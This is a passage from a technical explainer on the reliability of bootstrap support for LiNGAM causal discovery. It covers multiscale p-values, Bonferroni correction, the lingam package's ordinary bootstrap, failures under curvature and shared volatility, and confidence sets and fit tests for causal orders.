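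This corner shows why the ordinary bootstrap probability can't serve as a p-value. Each resample supports exactly one of the four hypotheses, so their bootstrap probabilities add up to 1. If two variables are unrelated and have the same symmetric distribution, no hypothesis is favored, and each bootstrap probability averages 0.25 over repeated datasets, whereas a calibrated p-value would average 0.5.

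Komatsu and colleagues simulated 1,280 datasets of 1,000 rows from each of five models, all with Laplace noise. For each dataset, they used 13 scales between 1/9 and 9, with 1,000 resamples at each scale, and set h to 3. This required 13,000 LiNGAM runs per dataset and more than 80 million in total.

Three of the models had two variables:

x1 = b x2 + e1

x2 = b x1 + e2

with b equal to 0, 0.01 or 0.1. When b is above zero, each variable causes the other, equally strongly. Komatsu and colleagues call these LiNGAM models, but they contain a feedback loop, which LiNGAM's assumptions exclude. The choice makes sense for a calibration test, which requires the truth to lie on a boundary. The boundary between a positive effect of x1 on x2 and a positive effect of x2 on x1 is the line where the two effects are equal. In a model without feedback at least one of them is zero, so the model can lie on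 this line only if both are.

The multiscale p-values were spread more evenly between 0 and 1 than the ordinary bootstrap probabilities. This is evidence that the correction works when the two directions are tied. It doesn't show how often MB-LiNGAM would reject the wrong direction when one variable causes the other, which is what most users would want to know.

The other two models had six variables and no feedback. One had no arrows, and the other had arrows of strength 0.5. Komatsu and colleagues tested the hypothesis that x2 has a positive direct effect on x3. In the model with arrows, x1 caused both x2 and x3, but neither of those directly caused the other, so the truth was at the corner in both models. The ordinary bootstrap rejected the hypothesis far more often than the chosen significance level, while the multiscale rejection rates were much closer to it. This improvement is reassuring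 because the theory's smoothness condition fails at the corner, although Komatsu and colleagues left a fuller study of non-smooth boundaries to future work. All the simulations used Laplace noise, so they provide little evidence about nearly Gaussian noise.

Small resamples can also contain too few distinct rows for DirectLiNGAM, which needs at least as many as there are variables. A resample of the usual size contains about 63 percent of the original rows, and one at σ² = 9 contains only about 10.5 percent. For a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, an analyst would need about 6,500 rows for the ordinary bootstrap and about 39,000 to include σ² = 9.

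### High p-values and unresolved directions

A high p-value for an arrow means the test found little evidence against the arrow, but it doesn't confirm it. If two variables are unrelated, a calibrated p-value for an arrow between them will exceed 0.5 in half of datasets and 0.9 in a tenth of them. The data may also be compatible with the opposite arrow. In a small sample, the test might reject none of the four hypotheses.

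Evidence for an arrow comes from rejecting the alternatives. Suppose the corrected p-values are 0.90 for a positive effect of x1 on x2, 0.03 for a positive effect of x2 on x1, and below 0.001 for a negative effect in either direction. At the 5 percent level, we reject all of these except the positive effect of x1 on x2. If the p-value for a positive effect of x2 on x1 were 0.12 instead, the direction would be unresolved, even though the p-value for a positive effect of x1 on x2 would still be 0.90.

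Even an arrow that survives alone has been compared with only three alternatives, all of which depend on LiNGAM's model being correct. None of the four hypotheses includes a hidden common cause. Komatsu and colleagues compare MB-LiNGAM with earlier tests, which check separately whether each effect is zero. If the model's assumptions are slightly wrong, both estimated effects may differ from zero, and those tests may reject both zeros without indicating which direction is better supported. MB-LiNGAM would still rank the directions, which Komatsu and colleagues see as an advantage. This is an advantage if the violation is mild and LiNGAM still tends to get the direction right. But a ranking doesn't warn the analyst that something is wrong with the model, as rejecting both zeros would.

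### Many arrows at once

A network with 100 variables has 4,950 pairs. If none are connected and each is tested once at the 5 percent level, about 248 will look connected by chance. The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one such false positive. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to control it, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For a 5 percent familywise rate across 4,950 tests, the threshold for each test is about 0.00001.

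In *Bootstrapping confidence intervals in linear non-Gaussian causal model* (2012), Thamvitayakul, Shimizu and colleagues assessed the strength of each arrow rather than its bootstrap probability. They ran DirectLiNGAM on many resamples and used the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each coefficient's estimates as the ends of its 95 percent confidence interval. They counted an arrow as significant if its interval excluded zero. Each pair of variables has a coefficient for each direction, so with 100 variables the Bonferroni correction must allow for 9,900 coefficients.

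They tested this on simulated data with four variables, and so 12 coefficients. Each of 5,000 trials used 1,000 rows and 2,000 resamples, with noise drawn from 18 non-Gaussian distributions. They also tried Mandel's approach, which uses the ranks of the bootstrap estimates to build intervals that should all be correct at once.

| | Familywise error, no true arrows | Familywise error, some true arrows | Share of reported arrows that were true | Share of true arrows found |
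|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6.5% | 20.5% | 96.4% | 86.5% |
| Bonferroni | 0.4% | 3.0% | 99.6% | 82.6% |
| Mandel | 0.3% | 3.0% | 99.7% | 80.5% |

Without a correction, one trial in five produced at least one false arrow when some true arrows were present. When there were no true arrows, the error rate was only 6.5 percent, although 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level would have given 46 percent. This is probably because LiNGAM sets at least one of the two coefficients for each pair of variables to exactly zero, so both intervals will contain zero if the direction changes from resample to resample.

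The Bonferroni correction brought the error rate below 5 percent, though it missed about 4 percent more of the true arrows. Mandel's approach performed about as well but took 47 minutes instead of a few seconds, so Thamvitayakul and colleagues recommended Bonferroni.

The correction requires more resamples as the number of variables grows. With 9,900 coefficients, each end of each interval must cut off about 2.5 resamples in a million. An analyst would need about 400,000 resamples to expect one estimate beyond each end, so the 1,000 or 2,000 that are enough for a single interval are far too few. The analyst could test only a small set of candidate arrows chosen in advance, but choosing them using the same data would reintroduce the multiple-comparisons problem.

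Adding resamples reduces only the randomness that comes from resampling. In *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals in DirectLiNGAM* (2012), Thamvitayakul and colleagues report that the bootstrap distribution of the coefficients was not close enough to the real one even with more resamples. They proposed a correction that brought the distribution closer and reduced the number of false arrows.

### How often the intervals are right

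A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated datasets. Hult and Zachariah (2020) checked this for LiNGAM while testing their own method in *Inference of Causal Effects when Control Variables are Unknown*. They generated data from a random graph with ten variables and used DirectLiNGAM to estimate the total effect of one variable on another. Each dataset had 10,000 rows, and they computed each interval from 100 resamples. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each kind of noise.

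The LiNGAM intervals contained the target in 92 of 100 runs with exponential noise and in 85 of 100 with Gumbel noise, which is also skewed. A perfect method would typically land within two or three points of 95 in 100 runs, so the 92 could easily be chance, but the 85 is too low to be explained that way. Part of the shortfall may come from using so few resamples, because only two or three estimates then lie beyond each end of an interval.

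Hult and Zachariah used LiNGAM's own estimate from a million rows as the target, rather than the true effect, so the test would not have counted an error that persists however much data LiNGAM has. LiNGAM can't identify the direction from Gaussian data, yet with Gaussian noise its intervals contained the target in all 100 runs. Those intervals were 2.01 wide on average, compared with 0.08 for exponential noise. LiNGAM's average estimate was 0.64, while Hult and Zachariah's method, which doesn't rely on non-Gaussian noise, averaged 1.79.

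### What the lingam package reports

Most people who compute these percentages probably use lingam, the Python package that Ikeuchi, Ide and colleagues (2023) describe in *Python package for causal discovery based on LiNGAM*. Prakash and colleagues write that the package implements Komatsu and colleagues' multiscale procedure. If so, its percentages would already be corrected for curvature.

In the LiNGAM source code, the bootstrap function lets the user set the number of resamples but not the size of each resample. It draws them with a function from scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, which by default samples with replacement and returns as many rows as the original dataset has, according to scikit-learn's *resample* page. The package then fits LiNGAM to each resample and calculates the fraction of resamples in which each arrow appears. It doesn't calculate z-values, fit a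 curve or extrapolate, so these fractions are ordinary bootstrap probabilities.

Consistent with the code, LiNGAM's *API Reference* lists no multiscale tool, and the citations requested on the LiNGAM project page don't include Komatsu and colleagues' work. The package can count positive and negative effects separately, as MB-LiNGAM does, but users who want multiscale p-values would have to write the resampling loop and the extrapolation themselves. The built-in function also resamples rows individually, which is appropriate only if the rows are independent, and tokens from the same document usually aren't.

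The LiNGAM package's tutorial, *Bootstrap*, generates 1,000 rows from a known graph with six variables, seven arrows and uniform noise, then runs DirectLiNGAM on 100 resamples. Each of the seven true arrows appears in at least 96 percent of the resamples, but the complete true graph appears in only 84 percent. A user relying on several arrows at once should therefore check how often they appear together.

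The true arrow from x3 to x2 appears in 96 percent of the resamples, and the reverse arrow appears in the other 4 percent. That 4 percent may not justify rejecting the reverse arrow at the 5 percent level, because its standard error with 100 resamples is about 2 points, and a correction like the one in the worked example could raise it above 5 percent.

In slides about the package, Shimizu (2021) advises users to interpret causal effects whose bootstrap probability exceeds a threshold, "say 5%", and a poster from the Japanese research centre RIKEN AIP (2023) repeats the advice. Apart from the bias, the threshold is reasonable for discarding effects that the data count against, but it is much too low as a standard of evidence for the effects that remain. In the tutorial, the total effects of x2 on x5 and on x0 have bootstrap probabilities of 9 and 7 percent. Both pass the threshold, but x2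 affects neither variable in the equations that generated the data.

A higher threshold would exclude these two effects, and a multiscale version of the software would give better-calibrated p-values. Neither change would correct an error that recurs in nearly every resample. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) reports relatively high rates of false discovery on real pairs of variables, even where LiNGAM's bootstrap support was very strong.

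## When the assumptions fail, the bootstrap can be certain of the wrong arrow

The bootstrap can strongly support a false arrow even when it works correctly. Resamples imitate new draws from the population, so if one of LiNGAM's assumptions is false in the population, it is false in every resample too, and LiNGAM can produce the same wrong arrow each time.

### Why more data can strengthen a false arrow

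Suppose X causes Y. DirectLiNGAM chooses the direction in which the residual depends less on the predictor. Let D be this dependence in the wrong direction minus the dependence in the true direction. DirectLiNGAM is right when D is positive.

With unlimited data, D would have a fixed value δ. If the assumptions hold, there is dependence only in the wrong direction, so δ is positive. If an assumption is false, there may be dependence in both directions, and the true direction could easily have more, which would make δ negative.

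With n rows, the estimate of D varies around δ with a standard deviation of about s/√n, where s is a constant. Estimates from the resamples vary around that estimate by about the same amount. So when δ is negative, the wrong arrow typically has a bootstrap probability of about Φ(|δ|√n/s), which approaches 1 as n grows. Even if |δ| is only s/20, this probability is typically 69 percent with 100 rows, 94 percent with 1,000, and more than 99.9999 percent with 10,000.

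A true arrow gains support at the same rate when δ is positive, so a bootstrap probability near 1 doesn't show the sign of δ.

### Why the multiscale correction doesn't help

The multiscale bootstrap corrects for the curvature of a hypothesis region's boundary, not for violated assumptions. Komatsu and colleagues define the region for an arrow as the set of points at which LiNGAM returns that arrow, so the p-value tests whether LiNGAM would return the arrow given unlimited data. LiNGAM's assumptions must hold for this to be equivalent to testing whether the arrow is true.

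The bias from curvature also disappears as the data grow. *Approximately unbiased tests of regions using multistep-multiscale bootstrap resampling* (Shimodaira, 2004) gives results for a spherical region in four dimensions, in cases where the exact p-value was 5 percent. The ordinary bootstrap probability was 0.85 percent with 10 rows, 2.73 percent with 100 and 4.12 percent with 1,000. The multiscale p-values at the same sample sizes were 5.29, 5.01 and 5.00 percent.

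Model error has the opposite effect. When δ is negative, the data typically lie at a distance d from the true arrow's region, and d grows in proportion to √n while the curvature term c shrinks. In the example with 10,000 rows, d would be about 5. If c were 0.1, the true arrow's bootstrap probability would be 1 − Φ(5.1) and its corrected p-value would be 1 − Φ(4.9). Both are below one in a million, so both tests would reject the true arrow.

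Biologists have the same problem with evolutionary trees. Kapli and Telford (2020), in *Topology-dependent asymmetry in systematic errors affects phylogenetic placement of Ctenophora and Xenacoelomorpha*, studied whether sponges or comb jellies are the most distant relatives of all other animals. They simulated 100 datasets from the sponge tree, then analysed them with a model that wrongly assumed the same mix of amino acids at every position in a protein. The model returned the comb-jelly tree for 98 of the 100 datasets, almost always with high bootstrap support. When the comb-jelly tree was true, the model returned it every time with 100 percent support. High support for the comb-jelly tree was therefore almost no evidence about which tree was true. A model that allowed the mix to vary found the sponge tree in 88 percent of the datasets simulated from that tree.

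*Visualizing differences in phylogenetic information content of alignments* repeats an older warning to biologists that "bootstrap support of 100% is not enough, the tree must also be correct".

### Curved relationships and Gaussian noise

Prakash and colleagues tested this for LiNGAM by simulating data in which X causes Y and breaking one assumption at a time. To break linearity, they made Y depend on the difference between X and a fixed point, raising the size of that difference to the power 1.5 or 3 and keeping its sign. To break non-Gaussianity, they gave X a Gaussian distribution and made the noise in Y progressively more Gaussian. For each setting, they generated 100 datasets of 3,000 rows and ran DirectLiNGAM with its ordinary bootstrap on each dataset.

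| Simulated data | Datasets in which DirectLiNGAM chose X → Y | Average bootstrap support for X → Y |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 99.6% |
| Curved, exponent 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Curved, exponent 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Linear, clearly non-Gaussian noise | 100% | 99.1% |
| Linear, slightly non-Gaussian noise | 96% | 95.2% |
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 45% | 42.9% |

The two columns never differ by much more than two points, so on average the bootstrap accurately estimated how often DirectLiNGAM would choose X → Y. With curved data, DirectLiNGAM never chose X → Y, and the bootstrap gave the wrong arrow, Y → X, 100 percent support.

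A straight line fitted to a curved relationship leaves the rest of the curve in the residual, so the residual depends on the predictor even in the true direction. Here that dependence was evidently stronger in the true direction than in the wrong one. Prakash and colleagues repeated the simulations with 20 to 1,500 rows, and DirectLiNGAM's support for the wrong arrow increased with the number of rows, as expected from the limit argument.

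Much milder curvature can be enough to reverse the arrow. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)*, by the same three researchers, used a similar simulation with more exponents. DirectLiNGAM was right in all 100 datasets at an exponent of 1.2 and wrong in all 100 at 1.25. The two curves are nearly identical, but δ presumably changes sign between them, and 3,000 rows are enough to make either answer look decisive.

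The paper's proposed remedy, also called CDSP, takes the dependence in each direction, subtracts the threshold for statistical significance and divides by the standard deviation. It then chooses the direction with the smaller result. CDSP was right in every dataset up to an exponent of 1.3, in 88 percent at 1.4 and in 57 percent at 1.5. It tolerated more curvature than DirectLiNGAM, but at an exponent of 3 both methods were wrong in every dataset.

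### Testing both directions

Prakash and colleagues propose testing each direction separately instead of comparing the two dependences. The first test's null hypothesis is that Y is a linear function of X plus noise independent of X. The second test's null hypothesis swaps X and Y.

Each test fits a straight line and measures the dependence between the residual and the predictor with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect dependence of any form. Because curvature ends up in the residual, one test checks for both linearity and independence. There are four possible outcomes:

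| | Y → X not rejected | Y → X rejected |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y not rejected | Inconclusive: too few data, or the direction isn't identifiable | Favours X → Y |
| X → Y rejected | Favours Y → X | Inconclusive: the model is probably wrong |

The procedure found the right direction in all 100 linear datasets with clearly non-Gaussian noise. It correctly rejected both directions in every curved dataset, where no linear model fits, and neither direction in every Gaussian dataset, where both fit.

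The two tests have less power than DirectLiNGAM. With slightly non-Gaussian noise, they chose the right direction in 70 percent of datasets and were inconclusive in the other 30 percent, while DirectLiNGAM was right in 96 percent and wrong in 4 percent. An analyst who used the two tests would lose 26 correct answers in every 100 datasets to avoid 4 wrong ones. That seems worthwhile for certifying an arrow, but less so for choosing candidates for an experiment.

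Prakash and colleagues also run both tests on each resample and report how often each outcome occurs. For the slightly non-Gaussian data, the averages were 68.8 percent for the right direction, 24.9 percent for rejecting neither, 5.2 percent for rejecting both and 1.1 percent for the wrong direction. They prove that the rate for the true direction approaches 1 as the dataset grows, if the tests and the bootstrap are consistent. They give each rate p, estimated from S resamples, a confidence interval of p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/S). This interval accounts only for the finite number of resamples, so it can be very narrow even when the dataset is small.

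Some software reports a p-value for each direction, and a common shortcut is to choose the direction with the larger one. This discards the most useful outcome, which is that both tests reject the model. If the p-values were 0.0001 and 0.003, for example, the shortcut would still return an arrow.

When the procedure rejects both directions, it doesn't reveal which assumption failed. Prakash and colleagues leave hidden common causes, feedback loops and dependent rows to future work. Their method handles only two variables, and testing many pairs separately could produce arrows that form a loop, so larger graphs need other tests.

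Large datasets pose another problem because the tests check whether the model is exactly right. At an exponent of 1.2, the relationship isn't linear, yet DirectLiNGAM found the correct direction every time. With enough rows, the two tests would reject both directions there too. Few real relationships are exactly linear, so in very large samples the tests may usually reject both directions, including in some cases where LiNGAM's arrow is correct.

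### Real pairs of variables

Prakash and colleagues applied the procedure to three real datasets in which the relationship looks roughly linear. In the first two, a ball rolls down a track and sensors record its speed near the start and again later. The initial speed causes the later one.

- In the first ball-track dataset, with 94 measurements, DirectLiNGAM chose the wrong direction with 61 percent bootstrap support. The two tests favoured the right direction, which was the outcome in 62 percent of resamples, and they rejected both directions in another 29 percent.
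- In the second, with 202 measurements, DirectLiNGAM was again wrong with 61 percent support. The two tests rejected neither direction.
- The third dataset has 365 daily measurements of temperature and ozone in Switzerland, where temperature is presumably the cause. DirectLiNGAM was wrong with 52 percent support, and the two tests rejected both directions. A separate fit test by Schkoda and Drton found a linear model plausible for these data only after adding a hidden common cause.

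DirectLiNGAM was wrong each time but never confident, so an analyst who looked at the bootstrap would have had reason for doubt.

*Causal Discovery via Statistical Power* reports that LiNGAM chose the wrong direction for 56 of Mooij and colleagues' 100 real pairs. LiNGAM's choice had bootstrap support of at least 90 percent in 57 pairs, and the paper counts 28 of those choices as wrong, which is about the error rate expected from random guessing.

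LiNGAM did better on the 34 pairs for which a straight line fitted better than a flexible curve after a penalty for complexity. Seventeen of these had bootstrap support of at least 90 percent, and 3 of the 17 were wrong. This suggests that curvature causes many of the confident errors. But with only 17 pairs, the true error rate could plausibly be from 4 to 43 percent. Nobody has confirmed all the directions by experiment, and some pairs may have hidden common causes.

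### Noise terms that share their volatility

Uncorrelated noise terms can still become volatile at the same time. In a turbulent month, for example, many prices may receive unusually large shocks, even if the direction of one shock doesn't predict the direction of another. Mesters, Ribot and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity* that this shared volatility can make LiNGAM return the wrong causal order even with infinite data.

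They use the earlier two-variable example, x1 = e1 and x2 = x1 + e2, in which k1 and k2 are the excess kurtoses of the noise terms. Let c now be the covariance of e1² and e2², which is zero when the noise terms are independent and positive when they share their volatility.

The covariance of the squared residual and squared predictor is then c instead of 0 in the true direction, and (k1 + k2 − 2c)/4 instead of (k1 + k2)/4 in the wrong one. A method that chooses the direction with the smaller absolute covariance will therefore be wrong if

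|k1 + k2 − 2c|/4 < c.

When k1 and k2 are positive, this happens whenever c exceeds (k1 + k2)/6.

For example, let e1 = σZ1 and e2 = σZ2, where Z1 and Z2 are independent uniform variables with variance 1. The shared factor σ² is 0.1 in half of the rows and 1.9 in the other half. Then c is 0.81 and each noise term has an excess kurtosis of 0.258. The covariance of squares is 0.81 in the true direction and −0.276 in the wrong one, so the method reverses the arrow. The problem isn't limited to this measure of dependence, though others would have different thresholds. Mesters and colleagues prove that a version of ICA-LiNGAM based on fourth moments also reverses the arrow when c is large enough, as does FastICA when it uses kurtosis.

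If Z1 and Z2 are Gaussian instead, k1 and k2 both equal 3c and the two directions tie exactly. Checking each noise term separately for non-Gaussianity is not enough, because each has heavy tails and would pass even though the data contain no information about direction.

### A weaker condition than independence

Mesters and colleagues propose a different model, the *linear mean-independent acyclic model* (LiMIAM), which allows shared volatility. One variable is mean independent of another if its average is the same at every value of the other. Suppose U is a standard Gaussian variable and V = U². Knowing V reveals the size of U but not its sign, so the average of U is 0 at every value of V, and U is mean independent of V. But V is not mean independent of U, because U determines V.

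LiMIAM uses this one-sidedness. If x1 causes x2, the average of e2 must not depend on e1, but the average of e1 may depend on e2, and the spread of either noise term may depend on the other. A hidden common cause may therefore affect the spread of both noise terms, but one that raises or lowers both variables violates the condition because it makes the noise terms correlated.

The algorithm, DirectLiMIAM, follows DirectLiNGAM except in how it chooses the next variable in the order. It regresses the other variables on each candidate, then fits a flexible curve to each residual as a function of that candidate. If the candidate has no causes among the remaining variables, the average of each residual doesn't vary with the candidate, so the curves are flat. DirectLiMIAM chooses the candidate with the flattest curves.

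This usually identifies the order, but there are exceptions, including the uniform example above, where e1 and e2 are interchangeable. Given their sum, each is half of it on average, so the curve is flat in both directions and DirectLiNGAM finds a tie. If the effect of x1 on x2 were 0.5 instead of 1, DirectLiNGAM would find the true order with enough data, but the covariance of squares would still favour the wrong one. Gaussian noise with shared volatility produces a tie whatever the size of the effect.

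Mesters and colleagues compared DirectLiNGAM and DirectLiMIAM on simulated graphs of two to six variables with 500 rows. They tested four noise shapes, each with independent noise and with three kinds of dependent noise, in which earlier noise terms affected the distribution of later ones but not their average. Neither algorithm was consistently better when the noise was independent. With dependent noise, DirectLiNGAM found the correct order much less often in many settings, and its disadvantage grew with the number of variables, while DirectLiMIAM still performed adequately.

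They also analysed monthly oil-market data from 1975 to 2025, after removing the influence of the previous 24 months. The six variables included oil production, oil prices, US consumer prices and surprises in OPEC announcements. DirectLiNGAM put production last in the causal order, although producers can't quickly adjust output to prices. An independence test on its estimated noise terms gave a p-value of 0.024. DirectLiMIAM put the OPEC surprises first, as economists would expect, and a test of its weaker assumption gave a p-value of 0.772.

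The independence test is a useful warning about DirectLiNGAM's graph, but the evidence for DirectLiMIAM's graph is weaker, because a high p-value doesn't confirm an assumption. The estimated effects among the surprises, production, inventories and industrial output are also all smaller than their standard errors or only slightly larger, so the data provide little evidence about the order of those four. The effects of surprises on oil prices and of oil prices on consumer prices are much clearer.

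LiMIAM also depends heavily on linearity. Its test for a first variable in effect checks whether the average of each other variable, given the candidate, is a linear function of the candidate. If the effects are curved, the true first variable would fail this test. Mesters and colleagues point out that if a model allowed any curve, mean independence could never identify a direction, because any variable equals its average given another variable plus a remainder that is mean-independent of the other.

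### Which failures the bootstrap reveals

Nearly Gaussian noise makes δ small. Sampling error can then change the sign of D, so different resamples give different arrows and the bootstrap probability is usually well below 1. More data will help unless the noise is exactly Gaussian. Curvature and dependent noise can instead make δ strongly negative. Nearly all resamples then give the wrong arrow, and more data increases their share.

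Resamples can disagree because the noise is nearly Gaussian, but also because curvature brings δ close to zero, as it probably does somewhere between the exponents 1.2 and 1.25. With enough data, the two tests can distinguish these cases, because they would reject neither direction for Gaussian noise and both directions for a curve.

A tie can also look like a confident result by chance. On a smooth boundary between two directions, bootstrap probabilities are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about one dataset in ten would give one direction or the other more than 95 percent support. The 43 to 57 percent split for Gaussian noise was an average over 100 datasets, and the split may have been much more lopsided in some of them. The two tests rejected neither direction in any of the 100.

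## Confidence sets and fit tests for whole graphs

Prakash and colleagues' two tests may both reject when a third measured variable influences both members of a pair, so an analyst with more than two variables can't simply run them on every pair. Wang, Kolar and Drton (2023), in *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings*, test a complete causal order instead. Their method returns every order that the data don't rule out, which may be one, thousands or none.

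### Testing one order

Suppose the candidate order is x1, ..., xm. If the order is correct, the variables before xj include all of its direct causes and none of its effects, so regressing xj on them leaves only its noise term, which is independent of them. If the order is wrong, at least one variable has one of its effects among its predictors, and with non-Gaussian noise its residual will usually depend on those predictors.

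The test has five steps:

1. Regress each variable, from the second onwards, on all the variables ahead of it.
2. Multiply each residual by several functions of each predictor, such as its square, cube and sine, and average the products over the rows. The test statistic for a variable is the largest of these averages in absolute value. Multiplying by the predictor itself would be useless, because least squares makes that average exactly zero.
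3. Create artificial datasets in which the residual really is independent of the predictors. To do this, keep the predictors as they are, draw residuals at random with replacement from the estimated ones, and add them to the fitted values. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on each artificial dataset.
4. Calculate the variable's p-value, which is the share of datasets, counting the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.
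5. Take the smallest of the m − 1 p-values and allow for having picked the smallest. With ten variables, a test of the whole order at the 5 percent level rejects it if the smallest p-value is below about 0.0057.

Step 3 is a residual bootstrap. It removes any dependence between residuals and predictors, so it shows how large the statistic would typically be without that dependence. Resampling whole rows, as the lingam package does, would preserve the dependence.

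The analyst has to repeat the regression each time because estimated coefficients always have some error, which leaves a little of each predictor in the residual even when the order is correct. Wang and colleagues point out that a test that ignores this error doesn't control its rate of false rejections.

### Reading the confidence set

The 95 percent confidence set contains every order that passes at the 5 percent level. Wang and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, any given correct order is in the set with probability at least 95 percent. A graph often has several correct orders, and the guarantee applies to each one separately, so the set may omit some of them.

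The proof requires m² log^(11/2)(n)/n to approach zero as the number of rows, n, grows. This condition doesn't give a usable sample size. At 10,000 rows, the logarithmic factor alone is about 200,000, so simulations are a better guide to real datasets.

If x1 comes before x2 in every surviving order, the analyst can conclude that x1 influences x2, directly or through other variables. If neither influenced the other, some correct order would put x2 first. The probability that all such conclusions from a 95 percent set are true is at least 90 percent, again in the limit.

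The set also gives confidence intervals for effects. To estimate the total effect of x1 on x2, the analyst regresses x2 on x1 and all variables ahead of x1, once for each surviving order in which x1 precedes x2. The final confidence set is the union of the intervals from these regressions, plus zero if any surviving order puts x2 before x1. For 90 percent confidence, both the set of orders and the individual intervals must be at the 95 percent level.

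When all the noise is Gaussian, the test has no power to reject wrong orders. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the set will contain most possible orders and provide little information about causes.

An empty set means that no order fits. If the model were correct, the set would be empty in at most 5 percent of large datasets, so an empty set is good evidence that an assumption is false. The problem could be curvature, a hidden common cause, a feedback loop or dependent noise, and the empty set doesn't show which. Building the set around a single best estimate would ensure that it is never empty, but Wang and colleagues prefer to allow an empty set because an analyst can rarely tell whether a violation is mild enough to ignore.

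A set that is small but not empty is harder to interpret. The data may be very informative, or a false assumption may have made the test reject the correct order and keep a wrong one. Wang and colleagues extended their method to curved effects by regressing on polynomials or splines, and simulated seven variables with fifth-degree polynomial effects. When they fitted polynomials of too low a degree, the test rejected almost every order, and the sets contained the correct one much less often than they should have. An analyst who saw only two or three orders left might have wrongly concluded that the data were informative.

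### Coverage and power in simulations

Wang and colleagues simulated 400 datasets in each setting, with ten variables and linear effects, and built a 90 percent confidence set for each dataset. The sets contained the correct causal order close to 90 percent of the time, whatever the sample size. They shrank as the data grew, but with 5,000 rows and symmetric noise they still held roughly 2 percent of all orders, which is more than 70,000 out of about 3.6 million.

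In a related simulation, they computed 80 percent intervals for the effect of one variable on another and compared them with intervals computed as if DirectLiNGAM's estimated causal order were certain.

| Noise | Rows | Coverage, all surviving orders | Coverage, DirectLiNGAM's order | Average length, all surviving orders | Average length, DirectLiNGAM's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 250 | 97% | 62% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
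| Gamma | 2,000 | 93% | 69% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Laplace | 250 | 99% | 56% | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Laplace | 2,000 | 98% | 68% | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The intervals based on DirectLiNGAM's order are short because they do not account for the possibility that the order is wrong. With 250 rows of data and gamma noise, that order led to a valid regression only 37 percent of the time. The intervals based on all surviving orders were wider than necessary, but their coverage never fell below 80 percent.

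The test's power depends heavily on the shape of the noise. With ten variables and 100 rows, Wang and colleagues measured how often a single regression test at the 10 percent level rejected a false hypothesis that placed a variable's effects among its predictors. The test rejected it 96 percent of the time with lognormal noise, 88 percent with gamma, 23 percent with Laplace and 5 percent with uniform, which is no better than chance. Using only sines and cosines in step 2 raised the power for symmetric noise but lowered it for other noise, and the analyst doesn't know the shape of the noise in advance.

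The test also misses some kinds of dependence, as does DirectLiMIAM. Step 2 averages the residual itself, not its square, so it detects dependence only if the residual's average changes with a predictor. Suppose x1 = e1 and x2 = x1 + e2, and the two noise terms have the same distribution. Then no choice of functions in step 2 would reliably reject the wrong order, however many rows the analyst had. An exact match like this is unlikely, but a near match also reduces the test's power.

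### How many variables the search can handle

Twenty variables have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders. To avoid testing them all, the algorithm builds orders from the front. If x5 fails the test when x2 and x7 come before it, the algorithm discards every order that begins x2, x7, x5. The result depends only on which variables come before x5, so the algorithm can reuse it for orders that begin x7, x2, x5. This leaves at most about 10 million regressions for 20 variables.

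Wang and colleagues found 20 variables feasible but doubt that the method will scale much further. If the data are uninformative and few causal orders fail the test, the search becomes exhaustive. A residual stream 4,096 numbers wide is far too large for this method, so an analyst would first have to choose a small set of features. Any omitted feature that influences two of the chosen ones becomes a hidden common cause.

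### An example with share prices

Wang and colleagues applied their method to 1,258 daily returns, from 2019 to 2023, for US shares grouped into 12 industries. The 95 percent confidence set contained more than 10,000 orders, about one in 45,000 of those possible. Utilities came first in all of them, so the method certified that utilities influence each of the other 11 industries, but it certified no other relation.

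DirectLiNGAM also put utilities first, but the rest of its order was much less certain. It placed manufacturing before chemicals, which implies that chemicals have no effect on manufacturing. Allowing for the other surviving orders, the 90 percent interval for that effect consists of zero, 0.27 to 0.41, and 0.98 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with no effect, a moderate one or a very strong one.

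Wang and colleagues explain the result for utilities by noting that utility shares respond to interest rates and market uncertainty. But these also affect other industries, which would make them hidden common causes. The model assumes there are none, so the result is less secure. Buying utility shares to push up their price might have no effect on manufacturing. The set wasn't empty, so the test didn't detect this problem.

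### Fit tests that don't need an order

In *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models*, Schkoda and Drton (2023) test fit rather than infer it from stability under the bootstrap. They test whether any linear model with independent noise terms could have produced the data, whatever its arrows and with or without feedback loops.

Their tests use moments, which are averages of products of the variables. For two variables with mean zero, the second and third moments form this array:

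| | | |
|---|---|---|
| E[x1²] | E[x1x2] | E[x2²] |
| E[x1³] | E[x1²x2] | E[x1x2²] |
| E[x1²x2] | E[x1x2²] | E[x2³] |

Suppose again that x1 = e1 and x2 = x1 + e2, where both noise terms have variance 1, and let s1 and s2 be their third moments. The rows are then (1, 1, 2), (s1, s1, s1) and (s1, s1, s1 + s2). Every row is a weighted sum of two patterns, (1, 1, 1) from e1 and (0, 0, 1) from e2, and three rows made from two patterns always have a determinant of zero.

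Curvature usually breaks this rule. If x2 also contained a small term a(x1² − 1) and the noise were Laplace, the determinant would be about −25a². A hidden common cause adds a third pattern, which also usually makes the determinant non-zero. Schkoda and Drton test whether the estimated array is further from satisfying the rule than sampling error can explain. Their combined test also checks a second condition that involves only the third moments.

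For larger models they use the same principle, that the number of patterns can't exceed the number of independent sources. The test for two variables and one hidden common cause needs cumulants (combinations of moments) up to the sixth order. A few extreme rows can dominate such high-order averages, and Schkoda and Drton found that this test needs more data to reach the same power.

The test of the model without a hidden common cause can't detect one when every source is symmetric, as with Laplace or uniform noise. The third moments of a linear model are then zero, so the array satisfies the rule however many hidden common causes there are. Schkoda and Drton simulated hidden common causes with gamma noise, which is skewed. Even then, the test lost power when the hidden cause became very strong, probably because it dominated the other noise and made the data look as if they had a single source.

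### Results on real pairs

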